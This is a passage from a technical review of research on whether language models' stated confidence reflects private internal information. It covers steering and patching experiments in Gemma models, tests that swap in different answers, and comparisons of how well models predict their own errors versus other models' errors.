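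In Gemma 4, the two probes used almost perpendicular directions, which Kumaran takes as further evidence of two separate representations. But on SimpleQA, Gemma 4 abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones. Since abstention was nearly unrelated to correctness, there is little reason to expect probes trained to predict the two to use similar directions.

To test for a causal effect on abstention, Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations over 100 answers with high stated confidence and over 100 with low stated confidence, and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector. Kumaran made a second vector from answers with high and low token confidence, removed from the stated-confidence vector any part that pointed along this second vector, and added the remainder to the activations at the last token of the decision prompt. Steering towards low confidence made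 Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 other questions. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention by less, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The part of the token-confidence vector that was independent of stated confidence also affected abstention.

So something in the activations that correlates with stated confidence, and is not just token confidence, can influence whether Gemma 4 commits. Kumaran did not test whether the same steering changes the rating. Kumaran compared the steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs steered by a random vector of the same size, but general disruption is an unlikely explanation because the two directions had opposite effects. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two vectors were too similar to separate, with a cosine similarity of about .80 in the relevant layers. The two kinds of confidence may therefore overlap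 inside Gemma 3 far more than one would expect from the correlation of .32 between its phrases and token scores.

### Steering abstention through confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had already produced a larger effect in Gemma 3. The model could choose one of four answers or abstain. They built a confidence vector from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred it only slightly. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28% of the time without steering. With the strongest steering, averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained 66.5% of the time when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence.

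That vector reflects both the model's confidence in an answer and how strongly it favored abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. But a large enough shift of this kind will always make a model that picks its most probable option abstain less, so the calculation nearly restates the effect. The Gemma 4 experiment avoids mixing confidence with the preference for abstaining by building its vectors from answers and ratings collected before the model could abstain.

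The earlier study does provide better evidence on visible cues. Kumaran and colleagues found that token confidence in GPT-4o had an effect about ten times as large as any of three other predictors of abstention: question difficulty, how closely retrieved documents matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's meaning. In all four models they tested, stated confidence improved the prediction further, and its correlation with token confidence was about .3 to .4. These results make it unlikely that the models abstained simply by recognizing difficult topics. They don't establish privileged access, because a capable outside model could extract much more from a question than these three measures do.

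### Readiness to commit as the thing reported

If stated confidence follows readiness to commit, it could accurately report an internal state even when it is a poor guide to correctness. Similarly, a person asked how heavy a box is might answer according to how tired their arms are. Their answer would depend on a real bodily state and predict whether they are about to put the box down, but it would be misleading about the weight. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reports a readiness to commit, although the prompt asks for the probability of being correct.

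Such a report would only partly be a direct readout, because the model would be reading out its readiness to commit to an answer but describing it as something else. It would still differ from an estimate made on request if the readiness existed before anyone asked for a rating. The probe results support that timing, and an earlier experiment by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues linked the position just after the answer to stated confidence. But neither result shows that the state is readiness to commit rather than a mistaken belief that the answer is right. In most situations the two occur together, because believing an answer is the usual reason to give it.

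Changing the consequences of a mistake would separate confidence from the decision to answer. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer may give it in a pub quiz and withhold it in a hospital while remaining 70% sure. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar when they told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold. According to their fitted model, GPT-4o had an even chance of abstaining when the threshold was 1.8 times its token confidence minus 98 points. For an answer with 80% token confidence, that threshold was about 46%. GPT-4o was using its confidence, but it abstained much more readily than the instruction required.

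GPT-4o was not asked to state its confidence under each threshold, and Kumaran collected all the ratings before mentioning abstention. A further test could have a model rate the same answers after being told the penalty for a mistake. The ratings should fall as the penalty rises if they reflect readiness to commit to an answer, and stay the same if they reflect a belief about correctness.

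## What happens when the rated answer is changed

A researcher can keep the question about the principality between France and Spain but replace the answer "Andorra" with "Monaco" before asking the model for its confidence. The stated confidence should fall if it describes the given answer, but barely change if it describes how hard the question is. *CALIBER* (2026) uses this distinction to set separate training targets for confidence stated before and after reasoning.

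Confidence in an answer should also stay the same when only the wording changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this, along with whether confidence differs between answers with different meanings.

A lower confidence number for "Monaco" would be evidence only against the explanation that the number comes from habit. But we can narrow down the source further by looking at which kinds of changes to the answer move the number, and by how much.

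### Different answers, similar confidence

Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, tested whether stated confidence depends on the answer at all. They used post-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, MMLU and LogiQA (a set of logical reasoning questions). They sampled up to 30 answers from the model for each TriviaQA question and used the listed options for the other two datasets. They then placed each answer after its question, one at a time, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible ratings, such as the digits 0 to 9.

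Seo and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, for every pair of answers to a question. If M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M). It ranges from zero, when P and Q are identical, to ln 2, or about .69. The values clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Seo and colleagues counted two distributions as similar if the divergence was .1 or less, and concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

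That threshold is generous. Suppose a model gives "9" a probability of .90 and "5" a probability of .10 when rating "Andorra", but .55 and .45 when rating "Monaco". The divergence is only .08, but the average rating, with each digit divided by 9, drops from .96 to .80. Many of the pairs also consist of two wrong answers, which should get similar ratings. Seo and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, pairing a correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the model, and the ratings again changed little.

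They also replaced the answer with padding (contentless filler), and the ratings stayed high. This could reflect either a readout of something about the question, such as whether the model knows the answer, or a habit of writing high numbers. A readout of that kind would give higher numbers on the questions the model gets right, but stated confidence had an AUROC of only .50 to .56 across the three datasets and three models (the third was Mistral-7B). The habit therefore fits the results better, although the probabilities behind the written ratings may have carried more information.

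### Training confidence to depend on the answer

Seo and colleagues developed a training method, also called ADVICE, to correct this. From 4,000 TriviaQA questions, they kept those the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. For the question of which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing license in 1998, they paired the correct answer, Nevada, with California. The training penalized the model if its ratings for the two answers were too alike, if the correct answer's average rating was not far enough above the wrong one's, or if the two averages did not add up to 1. Another loss term preserved the model's ability to answer questions.

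The table shows each measure before and after training.

| Model | Measure | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | .169 → .104 | .269 → .086 | .538 → .230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | .562 → .770 | .508 → .692 | .505 → .579 |
| Mistral-7B | ECE | .328 → .145 | .353 → .287 | .518 → .356 |
| Mistral-7B | AUROC | .516 → .747 | .515 → .627 | .521 → .593 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ECE | .219 → .062 | .210 → .056 | .391 → .119 |
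| Gemma-2-9B | AUROC | .527 → .774 | .501 → .659 | .509 → .578 |

Although the models trained only on TriviaQA, the gains carried over to other kinds of question. Accuracy changed by at most about three percentage points in the two models for which Seo and colleagues report it. After training, replacing the answer with padding lowered the ratings sharply.

Seo and colleagues conclude that neglect of the answer is the main cause of overconfidence, but the evidence that it is the main cause is thin. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains stated confidence to match correctness without contrasting two answers, gave Gemma a higher AUROC on all three datasets (.827, .757 and .714). On SciQ, the models got over 90% right, so uniformly high confidence was already nearly accurate. ADVICE raised Gemma's ECE there from .049 to .142 while improving its AUROC from .503 to .726.

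The training questions also leave open what the models learned. Seo and colleagues kept only questions that the model already answered correctly, so the correct answer in each pair was the model's first choice. The model could have learned to rate its first choice high and any other answer low. If the model assigns higher probability to its first choice when that choice is right, this rule would also improve AUROC.

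### Plausible wrong answers and unusual spellings

Kim and Kang gave the five models in their main experiment the usual confidence prompt, began each reply with "Guess:" and a supplied answer, and let the model write only the probability. The supplied answer was either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They did not tell the model who had written the answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, also substitute true answers for wrong ones, but they do so to locate the parts of a network that inflate confidence.

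| Comparison | Average difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | +.056 |
| Reference answer minus another accepted form of it (TriviaQA) | +.114 |
| Own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +.044 |
| Reference answer minus own wrong answer | −.008 |
| Own right answer minus a differently worded reference | +.005 |

The model rated the correct reference answer lower than the plausible wrong answer in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. This is poor discrimination, but it doesn't count heavily against readout, because a model that can't answer a question has little internal information favoring the correct answer. Plausible wrong answers were available only for questions that another model had got wrong, and the model giving the ratings answered only 24% of those correctly.

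When no suitable wrong answer was available, Kim and Kang supplied the reference answer to a different question, such as a person's name where the question asked for a country. The models gave these answers an average rating of only .183, so they did not ignore the answer altogether. But these questions were also easier, and the models got 76% of them right. The ratings could therefore be low because the supplied answer was obviously the wrong kind or because the model knew the right one. Supplying sensible wrong answers to easy questions would separate these explanations. Seo and colleagues came close to that test with their pairs of right and wrong answers, and the small differences they found suggest that it matters more whether the answer is obviously the wrong kind.

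Uncertainty may even make a model more willing to accept a wrong answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that an uncertain model relies on whatever claim is in the prompt. For each SimpleQA question, they added GPT-4.1's confidence in its main answer to its confidence in ten alternatives it had generated. As they predicted, the total was higher on questions the model had answered wrongly. Internal uncertainty could therefore raise a model's stated confidence in a supplied answer, although under direct readout that confidence should fall.

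Spelling had twice as large an effect on confidence as correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang compared the reference with the first form on the list. The models gave the reference .114 more confidence on average, and .152 more when the two strings differed. The reference matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the first listed form. When that form replaced the reference, the models gave the correct answer .019 less confidence than the plausible wrong one.

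Sensitivity to spelling could be a response to a surface cue, or it could come from reading out the probability of the exact string, since an unusual spelling also has a low token probability. Kim and Kang's token scores make the readout explanation unlikely. In the guess slot, on questions the models got wrong, their own answers had an average token score of .658 and the reference answers .105. A readout of these scores should give much higher confidence in the model's own answer than in the reference. Yet stated confidence in the two was almost identical on the wrongly answered questions where Kim and Kang compared them. Other wordings of the reference answer may hold some of its probability, but they would have to account for a very large gap.

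### An answer presented as the model's own

Kim and Kang did not say who wrote the answer, but they always put it in the model's reply. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) varied where the answer appeared. One prompt showed it as the model's reply to the question, and the other included it in the user's message. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases. The table shows how much higher confidence was on MMLU when the answer appeared as the model's reply.

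| Measure | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +.158 | +.076 |
| Percentage | +.181 | +.112 |
| Phrase | +.268 | +.222 |

For percentages, the effect ranged from .015 in Llama-3.1-70B to .354 in Qwen3-30B. It also appeared in tests without answer options, where the average for percentages was .080 on TruthfulQA, .101 on the math problems of GSM8K and .165 on an open-ended version of MMLU. Models' common tendency to agree too readily with users would have produced the opposite result.

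In the MMLU experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the model rate all four options in turn. The model would have chosen at most one of them, so most of the answers presented as its own were ones it wouldn't have chosen. The higher ratings therefore can't all come from the model's memory of having settled on an answer, and apparent authorship itself seems to act as a cue.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), which studies when models change their answers, provides independent support for this. A model shown its earlier answer tended to keep it. This tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. In that case, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

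A language model can reasonably use authorship as a cue, since its choice is itself evidence, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. Suppose a model picks the right option 70% of the time. Then 70% is a sensible rating for whichever option the conversation shows it picked. If four conversations each show it picking a different option, its four ratings could add up to 280% without any inconsistency. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found totals between about 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, which they treat as a sign of overconfidence. The totals for answers in the user's message, about 135% to 243%, are better evidence of overconfidence because the model has no choice of its own to take into account.

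The recommendation to move a model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence is based on lower ECE in every open model. On MMLU, however, only one in four of the rated answers was correct, so anything that lowered confidence would tend to lower ECE. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model judged the answers more carefully. The prompts also differed in other ways. One asked about "your answer" and used more messages, while the other asked about "the answer".

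### Belief or familiarity

Kim and Kang's models rated their own wrong answers .044 higher than another model's. Both sets of answers appeared in the same place with the same prompt, so the difference must come from the answers themselves, not from apparent authorship. It is much smaller than the average effect of authorship on percentages, .181, though the two studies used different models and questions.

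One explanation is that the rating draws on the model's own belief. If the model takes Monaco to be the principality between France and Spain, it should rate "Monaco" above "Liechtenstein", whoever proposed them. This would be compatible with direct readout of a separate evaluation. The other explanation is that the model tends to write familiar names and phrasings and also rates familiar text higher. Kim and Kang suggest that belief may be responsible, but they also point to earlier work that links models' preference for their own writing to familiarity. The preference does not depend on exact wording, since a differently worded reference answer got almost the same confidence as the model's own correct answer. This slightly favors belief, although reference answers usually have familiar wording too.

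A crossed design would separate the two. Suppose a model answers "Andorra" to one question and "Monaco" to a similar one. A researcher would then have the model rate both answers to both questions.

| Question | Rating of "Andorra" | Rating of "Monaco" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer is "Andorra" | 90% | 70% |
| Model's own answer is "Monaco" | 65% | 85% |

Each name appears once as the model's own answer and once as the alternative, so the two groups would have the same average rating if only the familiarity of the names mattered. The model's own answers average 87.5% and the alternatives 67.5%. The researcher should use questions that the model gets wrong, so that a preference for its own answers can't come from their being correct. A second model that gives different answers should rate the same pairs of question and answer, in case some wrong answers fit their questions better than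 others. If each model favors its own answers, the preference can't come from some answers seeming more plausible to both models.

Even this design has a limit, because the model did not generate the supplied answer in that context. The effect is negligible when a model's own answer is put back in its original place. Kim and Kang found that this changed average confidence by at most .022 in any setting and left 97% of individual ratings unchanged. With any other answer, the model still computes a probability for each supplied token and could read out that probability, but it did not choose the answer. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, as Kumaran argues, replacing the answer may remove part of what the rating normally measures. Moving an answer into the user's message also changes the context in which its tokens are scored. Researchers would need to measure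 the token score in both positions before attributing the whole difference in stated confidence to who wrote the answer.

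## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outside observer

If a model's stated confidence draws on private information, the model should predict its own errors better than a similar model that reads the same text. Researchers test this by having each of two models predict whether its own answers and the other's are correct. They need all four sets of predictions because a model that predicts its own errors better than the other model does may just be better at predicting any model's errors.

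### Separating private information from skill

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, and each predicts which answers are right. The table gives made-up AUROCs.

| Predictor | A's correctness | B's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | .84 | .78 |
| B | .75 | .77 |

A predicts A's correctness .09 better than B does, and B's correctness .01 better than B does. If A's greater skill gives it the same lead whichever model it judges, and each model gets the same bonus when it judges itself, then skill plus bonus is .09 and skill minus bonus is .01. The skill lead is therefore .05, and the bonus, or self-advantage, is .04. The self-advantage is also half the difference between the sum of the two self-prediction scores (1.61) and the sum of the two cross-prediction scores (1.53). This calculation cancels out both A's greater skill and any difference in how easy the two models' errors are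 to predict.

In this example, A predicts B's errors better than B does, even though B has private information about them. Comparing their accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether a model has private information, whichever predicts better.

### An early test with two Anthropic models

Kadavath and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2022 with models they had trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The estimate responded sensibly to context. For example, when a 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% if the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. But any outside model could also see the article, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general.

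To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Model A alone answered 650 of the TriviaQA test questions correctly, and model B alone answered 826 correctly. A's average P(IK) was .463 on the questions only it got right and .408 on those only B got right. B's average was .477 on the questions only it got right and .409 on those only A got right. The estimates were therefore somewhat specific to each model, but each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so it could have learned which topics it was good at without detecting anything about its state on a particular question.

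In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained A and B on the same record to predict whether A's answers were correct, then trained fresh copies of both to do the same for B's answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model trained as predictor | A's correctness | B's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | .863 | .846 |
| B | .863 | .872 |

Model B learned to predict its own errors better than model A did, but model A had no such advantage in predicting its own. The advantage a model has in predicting its own errors is only .013. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging.

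### Qwen and Llama predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the test with larger models from different developers. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each answered MMLU questions in free text, and another model graded the answers against the answer key. The researchers then trained each model to predict whether its own answers and the other model's answers were right, using about 10,000 graded examples from each. They tested the predictors on about 3,500 other questions, using the probability of "yes" as the prediction that the answer was right. The predictor saw the question and the full response in one condition, and only the question in the other. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

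| Text shown | Predictor | Qwen's correctness | Llama's correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and response | Qwen | .846 / .838 | .844 / .875 |
| Question and response | Llama | .844 / .784 | .807 / .788 |
| Question only | Qwen | .831 / .763 | .782 / .753 |
| Question only | Llama | .828 / .732 | .776 / .747 |

When the response was visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did (84.4% to 80.7%). Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%.

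If Qwen were better at judging both models by the same amount, though, the self-advantage would be zero. It is about −.02 on both measures, probably because an outsider can have information that the target lacks. If Llama has wrongly learned that Monaco lies between France and Spain, it will accept its own answer of "Monaco", while a model that has learned about Andorra will reject it. Two equally capable models with different gaps in their knowledge could each be better at catching the other's mistakes. An outsider that sees the target's answers may therefore judge them better than the target does, even if the target has private information about its own errors.

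Hiding the response removes most of this problem, and the two models then had nearly equal accuracy on each target. But these accuracies are not very informative, because none of the four trained predictors did better than always answering "yes", which would score about .835 for Qwen and .783 for Llama. AUROC is more informative, and it gives a self-advantage of about .013, the same as in the test by Kadavath and colleagues. With 3,500 questions, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly .02, so the result is compatible with no self-advantage or a small one, but a large one is unlikely.

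### Predictions without training

Training could hide a model's private information, because it changes the network that is supposed to have it. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested five smaller models without further training, with each model judging itself and the other four. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Predictor | Its own correctness | Others' correctness, range |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | .633 | .506 to .553 |
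| Qwen2.5-7B | .695 | .679 to .758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .717 | .677 to .742 |
| Qwen3-8B | .794 | .819 to .844 |
| Gemma-3-4B | .587 | .633 to .736 |

The five self-predictions average .685 and the 20 cross-predictions average .694, a self-advantage of −.009. Differences in skill cancel out because every model appears equally often as predictor and as target in both averages. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's errors, better even than the other four models were at predicting their own. Mistral predicted its own errors much better than it predicted other models' errors, but every other model predicted Mistral's errors better than Mistral did.

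The self-advantage was .029 in a separate comparison of untrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but .007 for the same pair in the larger test. Since two similar tests differed by this much, small gaps in either direction are weak evidence.

### What models learn from each other's mistakes

Xiao and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. This general predictor predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers (AUROC .867 versus .835). It also predicted the errors of Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, slightly better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers (.876 versus .853).

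Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that carries over between models and doesn't rely on introspection. The result for Phi-3-mini supports this, but the general predictor had eight times as many graded answers to learn from, so its lead doesn't show that a model's own record contains no special information. The study shows more clearly that a developer can get reliable confidence scores from a model other than the one that wrote the answers.

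### Questions on which models disagree

Ties between a model and an outsider may also arise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using linear probes instead of asking models for a judgment. They gave each question to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the question's last token, before any answer. They trained one probe to predict a model's correctness from its own activations, and others to predict it from another model's activations on the same question.

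Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, without supporting documents) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Across all the questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's activations. Only Gemma's had an advantage, on the factual questions. Gemma's activations were also often the best for predicting the other models' errors, so this advantage seems to reflect better prediction in general more than special access to its own errors.

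The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If an observer's activations encoded exactly which factual questions it would answer correctly, a probe on them could predict the target's correctness with about 80% accuracy, without any information about the target. A probe can therefore use the observer's private information about its own correctness, which hides any private information in the target.

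Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table below comes from an extended version with a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, which also served as an observer of the other three. Each cell gives the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, first over all questions and then over the disagreements. An asterisk marks a statistically significant lead.

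| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +.017* / +.023 | +.018* / +.034* | +.021* / +.025* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +.002 / +.032* | .000 / +.018* | −.012 / +.020* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −.005 / +.016 | −.010 / +.015* | −.007 / +.015* |
| Qwen3-32B | −.014 / .000 | −.010 / +.022* | −.006 / +.015* |

In the original comparison, the lead on disagreements was significant for all three models on all three factual datasets. When Qwen3-32B was added as a larger observer, seven of those nine leads stayed significant. On MATH there was no lead even where models disagreed, with differences between −.011 and −.004. In the main comparison, probes on other models also matched or beat a model's own probes on GSM1K, although each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 GSM1K questions.

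The difference between factual questions and math makes sense if factual recall depends on what a particular model memorized, while the difficulty of a math problem is mostly visible in the problem. The results by layer also fit this explanation. On factual questions, the lead was near zero in the earliest layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, where earlier research suggests that models retrieve facts. In math, no layer showed a consistent lead.

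### How much the disagreements reveal

The factual leads are small. Ashuach and colleagues also express each lead as a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score, so the AUROCs can be estimated. On the disagreements, the smaller models' own probes scored only about .50 to .57, against about .75 to .80 over all questions. A model's activations may contain information about its errors that another model's do not, but on these questions that information is barely enough to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

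Scoring only the disagreements also handicaps the outside probe. The observer that predicts the target will get the same questions right as it does is right about 80% of all questions, but wrong about every disagreement, so its borrowed information is misleading on the questions being scored. Some of the implied AUROCs for outside probes are indeed slightly below .5. Ashuach and colleagues argue that these questions aren't simply harder, because difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, and the outside probes' scores fell much further. But a misleading borrowed signal would also make the outside probes' scores fall further.

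The leads are still evidence that the activations contain information specific to each model, because otherwise no such information could have misled the outside probe. But they overstate the advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its errors on ordinary questions, where the same probes did about equally well.

Even private information may consist of cues. In another test, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained new probes on the activations. Across all questions in the factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. Much of the signal could therefore come from the model's familiarity with the people and places in a question. A model's familiarity with "Andorra" depends on its training and may be hard for an outside observer to measure, but confidence based on it would still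 be an inference of the kind Koriat described.

### Whether answers about grammar match a model's own probabilities

A model with perfect access to its own token probabilities could still predict its errors poorly, because whether an answer is right depends partly on the world. Song and colleagues avoid this problem in their study of grammar by testing whether a model's answers match its own probabilities, regardless of which sentence is correct.

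They used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. The direct measure of a model's preference is the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). For the prompted measure, they asked the model to choose a sentence and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". To remove any general bias toward "1", they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the log odds. For example, if the model gives S₁ a probability of .80 when it is listed first and .60 when it is listed second, the log odds are 1.39 and .41, and the preference is their average, .90.

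The main analysis used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's prompted answers and its own probabilities was never above .25, and the answers matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well. In a second experiment, models chose which of two words better continues a text, using 4,000 items from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Again, a model's answers did not match its own probabilities better than a similar model's. Larger models answered the grammar questions more accurately, but restricting the analysis to them did not change the conclusion.

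Song and colleagues require a self-advantage beyond what the similarity between two models would predict. This may be too strict, because a readout need not produce one. Suppose a model's answers are a noisy readout that correlates at .20 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at .90 with a second model's. If the noise is unrelated to either model's probabilities, the answers will correlate with the second model's probabilities at .20 × .90 = .18. The similarity between the models accounts for the whole drop from .20 to .18, so adjusting for it leaves no self-advantage, even though the answers are a readout.

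The results for unrelated models are more informative. If a model's prompted answers were a direct readout of its own probabilities, they should correlate much less with another model's probabilities when those are very different. The correlation was only about .03 lower for unrelated models than for the model itself, which suggests that the answers draw mostly on knowledge of grammar that the models share.

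*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses that the conclusion rests on null results. It suggests that, if the conclusion is right, models may judge sentences using explicit knowledge about language, similar to their knowledge of a bread recipe, and use different knowledge to produce text. The equivalent for confidence would be a model that rates its confidence using knowledge of which kinds of question are hard, without using the probabilities with which it wrote its answer.

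### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues, whose 2026 ICML paper defines introspection by privileged access, tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature. A high temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a sentence and then classified its sampling temperature as high or low.

The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for sentences about unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) than for sentences about elephants. These answers look like inferences from the visible oddness of the text.

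In a second experiment, the models judged their own sentences and those of other models, all generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Self-reports were no more accurate than outsiders' judgments, but neither beat guessing. This shows only that no model found a usable clue, not that an outsider could match a model that had found one.

Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask a network about, because the software applies it after the network has computed its logits and never gives the network the setting. The network's only private clue would be that the text contains tokens to which it had given low probabilities. The models' failure is therefore some evidence that they don't monitor such probabilities without prompting, but we can infer little from it about the uncertainty that the network represents in its activations.

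### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward*, a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3, to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, without first writing the reply. They then trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's behavior, but the first model predicted itself better. It also kept predicting itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behavior with further training, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized how it used to respond.

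This result is closer to token confidence than the studies of correctness are, because token probabilities measure what a model is likely to write. If a model can learn through training to predict its own replies, it might also learn to report how probable a reply is.

Song and colleagues raise several objections to Binder and colleagues' study. The models needed training to show a strong effect, so the result does not establish that ordinary models introspect. The two models also differed in ways other than their access to the first model's internal states. A model with different pretraining data or a different architecture may learn the first model's habits less well from the same examples, and Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the two models were. They also had no success with more complex tasks or tasks unlike those in training. Even so, Song and colleagues later cite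 the study as evidence of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning.

Part of the ability may be self-simulation. A model could begin computing its reply to the hypothetical question and get the second character from that computation. This would use the model's own network but would not require a representation of confidence. An outsider with access to the model could get the same information by asking it the question and reading the reply. The more recent *Me, Myself, and π* tries to separate introspection from general knowledge and from simulation in text, and reports that frontier models predict their own behavior better than peer models do. Like Binder and colleagues' result, this concerns what a model will do, not whether its answer is right.

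### From private information to the stated number

None of these experiments directly compares the confidence numbers that models state. Xiao and colleagues compared a model with an outsider using the probability of "yes", and Ashuach and colleagues used probes. If a trained predictor finds no private information, it is less likely that such information is easy to use, but the training examples, the prompt or the prediction method may have missed something that affects an ordinary report. Conversely, a probe can extract information from the activations after a question that the model doesn't use when it later writes "95%".

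A more direct test would be to ask two untrained models, A and B, to state their confidence in their own and each other's answers. Suppose B gives 80% confidence to 200 of A's answers, and A also states its confidence in those 200.

| A's stated confidence | B's stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 100 | 90 |
| 75% | 80% | 100 | 70 |

B rates all 200 answers the same, while A's ratings separate a group that is 90% right from one that is 70% right, so A's stated confidence contains information that B's lacks. Several outsiders should rate the answers, including some stronger than A, in case B missed a visible clue. The researcher should also hide which model wrote each answer, since raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer affect their ratings.

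If A's numbers still improved predictions of its errors after all this, they would contain information that none of the outside observers had extracted. That information could be A's uncertainty about each particular answer or a general knowledge of its own strengths. A researcher would have to change A's internal state to tell these apart.

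## Interventions on the model's internal activations

Stated confidence may correlate with an internal signal only because both depend on the same question and answer. Researchers can test for a causal link by changing a network's activations in one place, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the stated number changes. Three studies from 2026 did this and reached different conclusions. In one, the model retrieves an evaluation it made just after the answer. In another, it fails to read out an accurate estimate that its activations contain. In the third, a small set of components raises the number whether or not the answer is right.

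### Changing the activations around the answer

Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the model's earlier answer, a newline and a list of ten confidence phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model then wrote one of the phrases. The model's answers were right 77.4% of the time, and its ratings had an ECE of .12 and an AUROC of .71.

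According to the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence at the final colon of this prompt, while according to the cached retrieval hypothesis, it does so at the newline, before the request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues compared these hypotheses using three interventions, each applied to one position and one layer at a time.

The first intervention was steering, using a vector made from the difference between the average activations for 25 questions rated "Almost certain" and those for 25 rated "No chance". The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

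The second intervention was patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. The researchers first hid the answer by replacing its tokens' input vectors with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence rating fell to the lowest phrase on the scale. They then restored the original activation at a single position. If the rating recovers, that activation carries enough information to influence the rating.

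The third experiment tested whether the confidence rating depends on one activation by replacing that activation with an average over 100 other questions, while leaving the answer visible.

| Position in the prompt | Steering | Restoring the activation | Replacing it with an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No disruption |
| Newline after the answer | Moves the rating, most in layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, most in layer 25 | Partial disruption, most in layer 25 |
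| Token after the newline | No effect | No recovery | No disruption |
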